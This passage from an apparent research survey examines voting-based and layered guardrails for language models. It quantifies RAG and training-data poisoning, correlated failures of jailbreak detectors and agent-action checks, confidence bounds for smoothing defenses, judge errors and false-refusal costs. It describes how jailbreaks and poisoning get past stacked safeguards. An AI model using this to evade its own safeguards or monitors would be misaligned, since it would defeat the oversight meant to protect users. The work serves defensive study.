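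Retrieving more documents than the attacker has planted dilutes the attack, but Mohanty and colleagues cite a 41% success rate from the same experiments with 50 texts in the prompt, at most 10% of them malicious. When the texts are joined in one prompt, there is no limit on the influence of any one text. Taking a separate vote from each text would limit that influence, but five malicious votes can still win if fewer than five of the other 45 texts contain the right answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly describes the original attack as effective only when malicious texts outnumber those with the correct answer.

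*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) notes that if most of the retrieved documents are malicious, no rule for combining them can guarantee the right answer without an outside source of truth. The certificates also treat each document as a separate source, so six pages by one person under different names count as six sources. Tool results can be worse still, because an agent that looks up an account balance, for example, usually gets only one result, with no others to outvote it.

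### Questions that need several documents

Suppose someone asks where the director of a certain film was born. One document names the director and another gives their birthplace. A model that reads either document alone can't answer, so all ten votes may be "I don't know" even without an attacker. Quan and colleagues compared joined documents with RobustRAG, without an attack, on three sets of questions and three language models.

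| Questions | Documents joined | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69–78% | 63–67% |
| MS MARCO | 77–86% | 76–87% |
| HotpotQA | 71–76% | 55–57% |

RobustRAG lost between 16 and 21 percentage points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents. Giving each voter two documents barely helps, because only one of the 45 possible pairs contains both needed documents. With three documents per voter, eight of the 120 possible sets contain both, which is still far from a majority.

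Filtering documents and then joining the rest avoids some of this loss. RAGSentinel scored 61% to 69% on HotpotQA. ReliabilityRAG's filter may do worse on such questions because it removes every document that leads to "I don't know" when read alone. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a question into parts and voting on each one, but each part would need its own honest majority.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

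Voting also works against attackers who corrupt training data. The defender divides the training examples into disjoint groups, called shards, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A changed example affects only one shard and so at most one vote. The guarantee therefore follows from the gap between the top two vote counts, as it does for disjoint sets of input features.

In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker extended such certificates from classification to generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. In their largest test, they fine-tuned a small language model on each of 500 shards of 100 examples to choose among 150 software tools. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the vote produce a different valid tool call. Those examples are only 0.5% of the 50,000, but they can corrupt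 almost half of the votes because each can corrupt a different shard. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning.

They also certify that an attacker can't obtain one particular output, which is easier than certifying that nothing changes. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of an answer, with 12 votes for "I", seven for "You" and one for "Sure". Changing three votes is enough to replace "I" with "You". Making "Sure" win takes seven, because it has to overtake both other words. In tests with 20 shards of data on preferred answers, the first token was certified against any change on 45% to 70% of prompts when the attacker could change five examples. The first token of a chosen unsafe answer was certified as impossible on 96% to 99% of prompts.

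As in the jailbreak experiments, voting protected against attacks far larger than the certificate covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, which almost certainly put malicious examples in every shard. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models but less than 6% of the time when 20 models voted.

Training data suit this kind of voting better than prompts. A shard of 100 examples can be enough to teach a model the whole task, while a fragment of a prompt may contain very little information. The defender can also create hundreds of voters from training data, compared with about ten from retrieved documents, and there is no search step that favors the attacker's examples. If 50,000 training examples are split into 500 shards, with one vote per shard, an attacker who supplies 0.1% of the examples can corrupt at most 50 of the 500 votes.

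None of this applies to a malicious prompt, because all 500 models read the same prompt. They also start from the same pretrained model, so they may share weaknesses from before the fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker state that their certificates don't cover attacks through the prompt.

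## Do different guardrails fail on the same attacks?

Different guardrails often fail on the same attacks, more often than chance would explain. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents. Two language models each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% of dangerous actions got past both. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been 1.1%. The mistakes of a fixed set of rules and a language model were close to independent in the same test, but nobody was trying to fool both. It is unclear how much of the overlap between detectors comes from shared weaknesses and how much from some attacks being harder for any detector to recognize.

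### What the breakdown point leaves out

Ten detectors with a refusal threshold of six can tolerate four corrupted votes. The breakdown point is the same whatever the detectors have in common, so it doesn't measure how likely their votes are to fail together. If all ten share a blind spot, one prompt that exploits it corrupts all ten votes, which is more than the system can tolerate.

*RoPoLL* (2026) proves a version of this for panels of language models that score text. A panel can tolerate corruption of up to half its judges even if the honest judges' errors are correlated, but the guarantee then holds with lower probability. The bound on the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the panel grows if errors are independent, but stops improving if they are correlated. *RoPoLL* puts the typical correlation between judges at 0.3 to 0.7.

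### Two detectors

Suppose two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes. If each detector misses 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% when ρ = 0, 5.5% when ρ = 0.5 and 10% when ρ = 1. A correlated second detector can still be worth having, since at ρ = 0.5 it stops 45% of the attacks the first one misses.

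A low ρ doesn't always mean that the detectors complement each other. The number of attacks both detectors miss can't exceed the number the better one misses, which limits ρ when their miss rates differ. For detectors that miss 3% and 74% of attacks, ρ can't exceed about 0.10, even if the worse one misses everything the better one misses.

### More than two detectors

The simplest model of a shared weakness has a common cause. A share c of attacks fools every detector, and each detector independently misses a share q of the rest. If any one of N detectors can block a prompt, the attack succeeds with probability

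P(all N miss) = c + (1 − c)qᴺ.

Adding detectors shrinks the second term towards zero but never brings the total below c. When q = 0, extra detectors don't help. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this case for layers of safety techniques in general.

Detectors can also fail together without sharing any weakness. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985, for programs written by separate teams, that differences in difficulty are enough. Suppose each attack has its own probability θ of getting past a detector, and the detectors' mistakes on that attack are independent. If the average of θ is p, then

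P(both miss) = p² + Var(θ).

The variance is positive whenever some attacks are harder to detect than others. For example, suppose 20% of attacks are hard, and each detector misses half of those but catches all the easy ones. Each detector then misses 10% of all attacks, and any two detectors miss 5% of all attacks in common.

The table compares this example with independent mistakes and with a common cause. Every detector misses 10% of attacks in all three cases. The common-cause row uses c = 4.7% and q = 5.6%, so that any two detectors both miss 5% of attacks, as in the example.

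| Why detectors miss attacks | Two both miss | All ten miss | At least five of ten miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 1% | 0.00000001% | 0.16% |
| Common cause | 5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Hard and easy attacks | 5% | 0.02% | 12.5% |

The third column shows the failure rate of a one-blocker stack, in which a single refusal is enough, and the last column shows the failure rate with a refusal threshold of six. The correlation between any two detectors is about 0.44 in both of the bottom two rows, yet the one-blocker stack fails over 200 times as often in one as in the other. Knowing how pairs of detectors fail is therefore not enough to predict how a stack of ten will fail.

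When some attacks are hard and others easy, the majority vote does worse than a single detector, because a hard attack usually fools at least five of the ten. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) proves a limit on how often the majority can be wrong, even if the detectors' errors are not independent. A majority of five is wrong only when at least three detectors are wrong, so its error rate is at most a third of the sum of the five individual rates. If each detector has a 10% error rate, the majority's is at most 16.7%. The same argument gives a limit of 20% for ten detectors with a threshold of six. A one-blocker stack that runs its detectors side by side on the same prompt never misses more attacks than its best detector.

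### The robust-majority theorem

Correlation between detectors would not matter if someone could prove that most of them keep the right verdict under attack. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, states the condition for an odd number of models and a fixed set of permitted changes to an input. If more than half of the models give the same verdict on the input, and each of them keeps that verdict after every permitted change, then the majority verdict also stays the same. Those models form a majority whatever verdicts the others give, so the result does not require the models to be independent.

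The premise is hard to establish because, with nine detectors, someone has to prove for at least five of them that no permitted change to the prompt alters their "refuse" verdict. A stack that refuses whenever any one detector does would need only one such proof. Majority voting is useful mainly because it can give the same assurance with fewer false refusals.

The robust detectors must also agree. Suppose three of five detectors never change their verdict, but two of them say "refuse" and one says "allow". An attacker who gets the other two to say "allow" wins by three votes to two. A detector that allows everything is also perfectly robust by this definition, because its verdict never changes, so a majority of such detectors satisfies the theorem but lets every attack through.

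Maloyan permits only changes within a fixed distance of the original input. In discussing a related bound, the thesis notes that jailbreaks and prompt injections go beyond such a distance. Attacks written in ordinary language similarly go beyond the changes that the token-based certificates cover.

Maloyan also gives a probabilistic version, in which a large enough committee is robust on nearly all inputs if each model is robustly correct on more than half of them and the models succeed independently. Maloyan calls independence an idealization, because models trained on overlapping data share biases. In the thesis's experiments, an automated attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against the most vulnerable judge model and 19.3% against a committee of seven different models. Some of that drop may come from the committee's stronger judges, which would resist more attacks than the weakest one even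 without a vote.

### Seven safeguards under attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the August 2026 study of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, measured correlated failure with an attacker who knew the defenses. It separates three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability of requests:** whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a new prompt for each safeguard.
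- **Shared failure on prompts:** whether two safeguards let through the same prompt. This is the quantity in the formula for two detectors.
- **Failure of the whole stack:** how often an attacker who targets all the safeguards together succeeds.

To measure the first quantity, the researchers ran a genetic search for readable jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests, three times against each safeguard. For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlation between which requests got through was 0.49 to 0.65. This is weak evidence of a shared weakness, because separate runs of the search against Vicuna with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that level, by at most 0.026, far less than the uncertainty in the estimates.

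Much of the correlation arises because Vicuna answers some requests far more readily than others. Accounting for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard reduced the average correlation between the non-guard pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama 2 the drop was only 34%, but the estimates are less stable because the attack succeeded on just 15% of requests.

A correlation near 0.6 is far from zero, so these results don't show that the safeguards are independent. Repeated attacks on an unprotected model produce the same correlation, so the results don't show a shared mechanism either. The correlation that remains after accounting for difficulty could come from the benchmark, the automated grader or the model that all seven safeguards protect, and the experiment doesn't separate these sources.

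The next table gives attack success rates for the genetic search and for a second attack, which uses a language model to revise the attack prompt based on the target's replies. The second attack tested about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts as the genetic search. The two probes are small classifiers that read Vicuna's internal activations, and perturbation voting is a SmoothLLM-type defense that uses four perturbed copies of each prompt.

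| Safeguard | Genetic search | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% |
| Filter for odd tokens | 74% | 24% |
| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation voting | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The smaller search budget probably explains why the second attack did worse in most rows, but it can't explain why that attack did better against the guard model. The system prompt did nothing against the genetic search but was the best safeguard against the second attack. A designer who tested only one attack would have picked the wrong safeguard for the other. Any measurement of diversity has the same problem, because it depends on which safeguards the chosen attack defeats.

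Two guardrails' failures can be highly correlated on shared prompts because neither guardrail works. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 across 800 prompts because neither blocked any of them. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800, which left too few failures to compare with those of the other guardrails. The study calls measuring diversity among effective safeguards an open problem.

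The researchers also removed the guard model from the full stack and attacked the other six safeguards together. The attacks succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with 65% against the strongest of the six alone. Separate tests of the six would have predicted 47%, the share of requests that defeated every one of them. None of the four pairs of safeguards the researchers assembled resisted attacks better than its stronger member alone.

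The study attributes this gap to interactions between safeguards, but some of it comes from the randomness of the search. Two separate runs against an unprotected model would both succeed on about 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67% of requests, by the formula for two detectors, although each run succeeds on 74%. Combining separate tests would therefore show a seven-point drop in attack success even if the safeguards did nothing. For the three pairs without perturbation voting, the rates predicted from separate tests were 65% to 67%, and the measured rates were 72% to 76%.

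### Gates on agent actions

An AI agent with tools can delete a database with a single command, so some operators check each action before it runs. Yang tested whether five such checks fail on the same actions, using 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the other four were general-purpose chat models used as judges.

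| Pair | Misses separately | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

For the two judges, ρ works out at about 0.43. For the rules and the judge it is about zero. Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would miss as many actions:

equivalent layers = ln P(all miss) / ln g,

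where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The two judges are worth 1.32 layers, and the rules with a judge are worth 2.06. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. When Yang counted actions referred to a human as misses, an OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge together were worth only 1.26 layers.

A check's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to a panel. On the same strict count, the rules caught between 17 and 28 actions that a panel of three judges missed, depending on the panel. A fourth judge caught between 0 and 13 such actions. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own, caught two or three of the actions that each panel missed. An extension to the main rules lowered their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught none of the actions that the panels missed.

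The finding that rules and judges fail almost independently needs several qualifications. Some of the test actions came from the set used to tune the rules, and the developers had added rules after finding gaps on another set. On a third set, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. On a collection from another team, the failures of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang's statistical test for independence also failed, so the study detected no correlation but did not show that there is none.

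Nobody wrote the actions to evade the checks, either. Someone who has studied the rules could phrase a dangerous action so that it triggers none of them, and then detection depends only on the judge's accuracy. Adaptive attackers have repeatedly defeated defenses, including whole pipelines of safeguards, that looked strong in fixed tests.

### How different are different models?

Designers who want varied detectors might train the same kind of model several times. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much variety this produces. They safety-trained each of 75 small language models twice, with the same examples in a different order. They measured how often each of the 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts and correlated these rates between models.

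| What differs between two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Order of the safety training examples | 0.984 |
| Also the random seed of the original training | 0.811 |
| Also the original training data | 0.779 |

Safety-training one base model several times therefore produces almost the same weaknesses. Repeating the base model's training as well makes more difference, and also changing the data adds little. Averages across all prompts overstate how much this retraining protects against the strongest ones. The tenth of prompts that worked best against one model still worked 92% as often against a model trained with different data and a different seed. These were 1-billion-parameter models that refused prompts themselves, so dedicated guard models may differ more.

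Models from different companies share many mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how sentences relate to each other, for example whether one follows from another. The average correlation between their errors on the main test was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as k correlated ones:

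effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For nine judges this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

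The breakdown point still depends on the nine judges, not the 2.18 effective votes, so an attacker who has to corrupt judges one by one needs five of them. The lower number matters when a single text can mislead several judges at once, as a jailbreak can.

Software engineers had already encountered this problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents built on 23 models write 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed on the same inputs, much as Knight and Leveson had found in 1986 with programs written by people.

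Some evidence points the other way. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examined how often four safety judges reversed a clear verdict after a change that should have made no difference. For every pair, both judges reversed in less than 20% of the cases where at least one did. Two independent judges that each reversed 30% of verdicts would have an overlap of about 18%, so the result is compatible with independence at that rate. But if each reversed only 10%, an overlap of 20% would mean a correlation of about 0.26. The changes tested were also harmless, whereas an attacker searches for changes that affect several judges at once.

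### One blocker or a majority?

When only a minority of detectors recognize an attack, a majority vote discards the correct answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found this in panels of three fact-checking language models. The panels often declared a claim simply true or false when the evidence was contradictory. In almost half of these errors, one model had correctly reported the contradiction, but the other two outvoted it.

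Guard models also tend to fail on the same attacks. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. At least seven of the ten failed on 291 prompts, mostly role-play jailbreaks and requests presented as research. If the ten had made mistakes independently at their measured rates, we would expect about 140 such prompts. Some of the excess is presumably due to differences in difficulty, since the collection mixed blunt requests with carefully disguised ones.

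Young's study added 145 prompts, nearly all of them attacks, to the public collections. The nine models with published figures classified between 24% and 51% of these prompts correctly. At those rates, a majority vote has no tolerance left, even before an attacker corrupts any of the models. A stack that blocks a prompt when any one model flags it could still catch many of these attacks, but the ten models each wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 36% of harmless prompts. If those mistakes were independent, a stack of all ten would block 76% of harmless prompts.

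Correlation reduces the number of harmless prompts a stack refuses, because detectors that wrongly flag the same prompts add fewer new refusals. In the seven-safeguard study, combining the results of separate tests gave a refusal rate of 60% on harmless prompts, compared with the 81% expected if the safeguards' refusals were independent. However, the assembled stack produced extra refusals that canceled out this reduction.

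A threshold between one and a majority can be a good compromise, but only against some kinds of correlated failure. In the earlier example with hard and easy attacks, lowering the threshold from six refusals to two cuts the failure rate from 12.5% to 0.2%. If Young's ten models made independent mistakes, requiring two flags instead of one would cut false refusals from 76% to 35%. When failures have a common cause, the failure rate stays at 4.7% or more at any threshold, and only a detector without the shared blind spot can lower it.

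## How many votes are needed before a guarantee can be stated, and what do they cost?

A guardrail that votes on randomly altered copies of a prompt needs at least five or six unanimous votes to establish with 95% confidence that it refuses the prompt more often than not. Stronger guarantees require dozens or even thousands of votes. Extra votes reduce sampling error, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about the attack or a judge that misclassifies answers. Each vote requires a model call, and altering the prompt causes false refusals and worse answers.

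### From counted votes to a lower bound

Let p be the probability that a randomly altered copy of a harmful request gets a refusal. A certificate for random subsets subtracts from p the largest share of votes the attack could corrupt, then checks that the remainder exceeds the refusal threshold. There are usually too many possible copies to compute p exactly, so the defender runs N of them and counts the refusals. If ten out of ten are refused, p could be 1, but it could also be 0.8, which would produce ten straight refusals 11% of the time. A certificate therefore has to use a lower confidence bound in place of p, which exceeds the true p only if the sample had an unusually high share of refusals.

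The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is easy to derive when the vote is unanimous. All N copies refuse with probability pᴺ. If the defender accepts a chance α of overstating p, any p for which pᴺ is below α makes the observed result too unlikely and can be ruled out. The smallest value left satisfies pᴺ = α, so

lower bound = α^(1/N).

For one-sided 95% confidence, α is 0.05. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between its upper and lower ends, so 0.025 replaces 0.05. Pratap and colleagues use the two-sided version and find that a vote needs at least six copies for the lower bound to exceed one half. Five unanimous votes give a bound of 0.478, and six give 0.541.

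| Value that p must exceed | Unanimous votes, 95% two-sided | 95% one-sided | 99.9% one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 29 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 368 | 299 | 688 |

A guardrail with four copies can't certify anything at 95% confidence, even if all four agree. At that level, certifying 1,000 prompts can produce up to 50 unfounded certificates on average. At 99.9%, the level Cheng and colleagues use, the maximum average is one.

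The threshold that p must exceed depends on the size of the attack. In the earlier 200-token prompt, each voter reads ten random tokens and the majority decides. The next table uses one-sided 95% confidence.

| Overwritten tokens | Votes they can corrupt | Value that p must exceed | Unanimous votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.55 | 6 |
| 8 | 34% | 0.84 | 18 |
| 13 | 49.8% | 0.998 | about 1,200 |

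At 13 tokens, the limit for perfect voters, a single "allow" among the 1,200 votes would be enough to lose the certificate.

### When the votes disagree

If K of N copies refuse, the lower bound is the value of p at which K or more refusals would occur with probability α. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies software for recognizing copies of known images, gives this bound as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters K and N − K + 1. Standard statistical software can compute this quantile.

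For nine refusals out of ten at one-sided 95% confidence, the equation is short enough to write out:

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.606.

Ten refusals out of ten would give a lower bound on p of 0.741, so one dissenting vote lowers the bound a lot. Eight out of ten give 0.493. In the running example, where the refusal threshold is six, eight votes are therefore enough to refuse the prompt but not to certify that p is above one half. If 80% of the copies refuse in a larger sample, the bound rises to about 0.72 with 100 copies and 0.78 with 1,000.

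The one-sided bound assumes that the defender decided in advance which verdict to certify. If p is one half and the defender certifies whichever verdict wins, all five copies agree on a verdict 6.25% of the time, which is more than the promised 5%. *Double Down on Defense* avoids this by choosing the verdict with one sample and computing the bound from a fresh one. A defender who only certifies refusals doesn't have this problem.

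Even with a bound on p, the outcome on a particular occasion is random, because the guardrail draws new copies when the attacked prompt arrives. If the attack leaves the refusal probability at 0.6, a guardrail with ten votes and a threshold of six refuses the prompt only 63% of the time. With a hundred votes and a threshold of 51, it does so 97% of the time. The defender therefore needs many copies in advance to establish the certificate, and enough copies in operation to refuse attacked prompts reliably.

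### What more copies can't fix

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes about four times as many. Adding copies does not reduce errors in the assumptions. Pratap and colleagues ran semantic smoothing with seven reworded copies. Seven unanimous votes give a two-sided bound of 0.59, which is enough to certify a refusal, yet 192 of their 1,200 attacks succeeded. The votes on each prompt tended to be nearly all safe or nearly all harmful, so the rewordings must usually have kept whatever made the attack work. An unlucky draw of seven copies could explain a success only when a minority of the possible rewordings jailbreak the model. With 700 copies, the prompts whose votes were nearly all harmful or nearly all safe would get the same verdict with more certainty.

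Some guarantees also depend on numbers estimated from a sample of attacks, such as the 4.4% success rate after six character changes in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's case study. If that rate came from 22 successes in 500 attacks, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be about 6.2%. Using the upper bound would hardly change their result for ten copies. Narrowing the gap between the estimate and the bound requires more attacks rather than more copies of each prompt, and even a million GCG suffixes would provide little evidence about other kinds of attack.

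### One judge for all the votes

In SmoothLLM and similar defenses, the same judge labels every answer, so an attack that reliably makes the judge mislabel answers corrupts every vote. Voting removes most of the judge's random mistakes, but if the judge consistently mislabels a certain kind of answer, adding more copies of the prompt doesn't correct the error.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* has data on both kinds of error. The researchers sent 6,474 pairs of identical requests to their automated grader, and its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of the pairs. To remove this noise, they graded each answer five times and took the majority. A person then labeled 80 answers on which all five gradings agreed, and reached the same verdict on only 63 (79%). Repeated grading had dealt with the random errors but not with these disagreements. The grader's errors don't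 explain all of them, since the person repeated their own earlier verdict on only 93% of a larger set of answers.

The grader also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader found that 167 of those were harmful. A safety-trained grader may refuse to grade the harmful answers it is supposed to identify. If the researchers had counted those refusals as failed attacks, they would have underestimated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most defenses.

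A judge can also mistake a harmless reply for a jailbreak. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters in each copy, the model often replied that the question was "a series of unrelated words and symbols". Their keyword judge counted this as a jailbreak because the reply contained none of the listed refusal phrases. As a result, changing more characters sometimes appeared to make attacks more successful. They saw this mainly with four or fewer copies, so the confused replies were probably a minority that larger votes could outweigh. At a higher rate of changes, these replies could become the majority, and then adding more votes would not correct the error.

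*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested judges on a much larger scale. It used 100 harmful requests to attack four open-weight models with five methods, including GCG, PAIR and plain repetition of the request. One judge selected the answers that looked harmful, and people rated 6,642 of them from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Only 1,437 answers, or 22%, were rated 3 or higher, the threshold for counting as harmful.

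The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced set of 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did little better. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Moving a judge's cut-off didn't help much, because harmful and harmless answers received similar scores. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%.

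Using several judges didn't solve the problem. Their average score had no clear relationship to the human ratings, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% on answers that all the other judges got wrong.

These figures describe answers that are harder to judge than usual, because the researchers left out everything the first judge labeled safe, including most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognize. A judge inside a guardrail also handles those refusals, so its overall accuracy should be much higher. But attackers look for answers that judges get wrong, and one attack, Best-of-N, found them by accident. It tries up to 10,000 variations of a request until a judge reports success. In one comparison it appeared to be the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

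### Model calls and waiting time

A vote over N copies takes N model calls instead of one. Running the copies at the same time avoids much of the added delay. On Vicuna, Robey and colleagues measured 3.7 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. On Llama 2, with a slower processor, the time rose from 3.3 to 4.4 seconds.

The operator still pays for every copy, however. *SecurityLingua* (2025) measured the extra cost per prompt of both well-known defenses:

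| Defense | Extra tokens | Extra delay, one copy at a time | Extra delay, copies run together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 4,260 | 2.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Erase-and-check | about 9,000 | 4.2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

GCG uses about 256,000 model calls to find one suffix, and SmoothLLM rarely needs more than 20 to stop it. Robey and colleagues argue from these figures that the attacker bears most of the computing burden, but the comparison favors the defense too much, because the attacker searches once per suffix while the defender makes extra calls for every prompt, including harmless ones. At ten calls per prompt, the defense has made as many calls as the suffix search after 25,600 prompts, which a busy service could receive in minutes. An attacker who copies a role-play jailbreak from a website needs almost no computation.

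Computing a certificate takes far more computation than ordinary use. The certification runs by Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies per bound and took about 450 hours of processor time on high-end chips. A developer can do this once for a collection of test requests, but not for every user message.

### False refusals

The false-refusal rate of a SmoothLLM-type defense varies widely with the model and the harmless prompts used to measure it. The first row below comes from *SoK* (2026), a September survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses. The other two come from the study of seven safeguards, whose version of the defense used four copies of each prompt and changed 10% of the characters in each copy.

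| Model and harmless prompts | No defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 8% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B, JailbreakBench | 8% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B, OR-Bench | 16% | 31% |

XSTest and OR-Bench consist of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals than these benchmarks show. *SecurityLingua* reports that SmoothLLM rejected about 4% of queries in its tests, but *SoK* (2025), an earlier comparison of guardrails, lists SmoothLLM among those with comparatively high false-positive rates.

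The 2026 survey's results for the token-deleting defenses were much worse than those in the original papers. Erase-and-check refused 46.8% of the harmless questions, and the Robustly Aligned LLM refused all of them. Cao and colleagues had tested the Robustly Aligned LLM on two older models and found that it hardly affected harmless questions. Their settings may not suit the newer model, or the newer model may apologize more often when given incomplete text. Either way, an operator can't assume that a false-refusal rate measured on one model will hold for another.

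The same guardrail can also wrongly flag very different shares of questions about the same subject, so a company could truthfully advertise either a low rate or a high one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a harder collection of science questions.

A small test also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 20% in the second row of the table comes from 100 prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 29%. Even if a guardrail refuses none of 100 harmless prompts, the formula for unanimous votes gives an upper bound of 3% on its true refusal rate.

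### Worse answers

Altering the prompt can make an answer worse even when the guardrail doesn't refuse. Robey and colleagues measured this with PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. The figures are for Llama 2 with 5% of the characters changed. They date from 2023, but few later studies have varied the number of copies this way.

| Copies | Scattered changes | One contiguous patch |
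|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 64.3% | 70.3% |

Using more copies recovers some of the lost accuracy as well as improving security. But guessing would get 50% on PIQA, and even with 20 copies, Llama 2 loses almost half of its advantage over guessing when the changes are scattered. It loses about a quarter when the changes are made in a patch, which protects less well against short suffixes. Robey and colleagues report PIQA results only for changes of 2% and 5%, while many tests of the defense, including the audit by Pratap and colleagues, change 10%.

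Newer results vary widely. In the 2026 survey, SmoothLLM lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at answering safe prompts and refusing unsafe ones from 94.4% to 90.7%. Part of that loss came from the model answering more of the unsafe prompts, 8% instead of 2.5%. This fits the suggestion by Pratap and colleagues that misspellings can weaken a model's own refusals. The accuracy loss was much larger in tests by Cheng and colleagues, about 22 percentage points, probably because they set SmoothLLM's noise to match a defense that hides 30% of the tokens.

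### What a tolerance claim has to state

A statement such as "tolerates 30% adversarial content" is unusable without the conditions behind it. Suppose a developer tests the guardrail whose voters each read ten random tokens of a 200-token harmful request, and 950 of 1,000 votes are "refuse". The lower bound on p is then about 0.92 at 99.9% confidence. Overwriting six tokens can corrupt at most 27% of the votes, which leaves a refusal probability of at least 0.65. With 100 votes in operation and a threshold of 51, the guardrail refuses the attacked request more than 99.8% of the time. A complete claim would contain the following:

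| What to state | In this example |
|---|---|
| Unit corrupted | 6 of 200 tokens (3%), which can corrupt up to 27% of the votes |
| Attack type | overwriting any tokens of the tested request, but not rewording it at greater length |
| Refusal threshold | 51 of 100 votes |
| Margin | at least 0.41, the bound of 0.92 minus the threshold of 0.51 |
| Confidence level | 99.9%, one-sided, from 1,000 sampled votes |
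| False-refusal rate | 4 of 400 prompts from a named collection, so at most 2.3% with 95% confidence |

The example is optimistic, since few detectors could recognize a harmful request from ten scattered tokens 95% of the time. It also shows why the unit matters, because the same guarantee is 3% in one unit and 27% in another.

Published claims seldom include all six items. The case study by Kumarappan and Mehrotra comes closer than most because it reports the attack, the model, the number of changed characters and the number of copies, with enough detail to calculate the margin. But it gives no confidence level for the fitted curve, and it recommends changing 10% of the characters in every prompt without reporting how many harmless prompts the model would then refuse.
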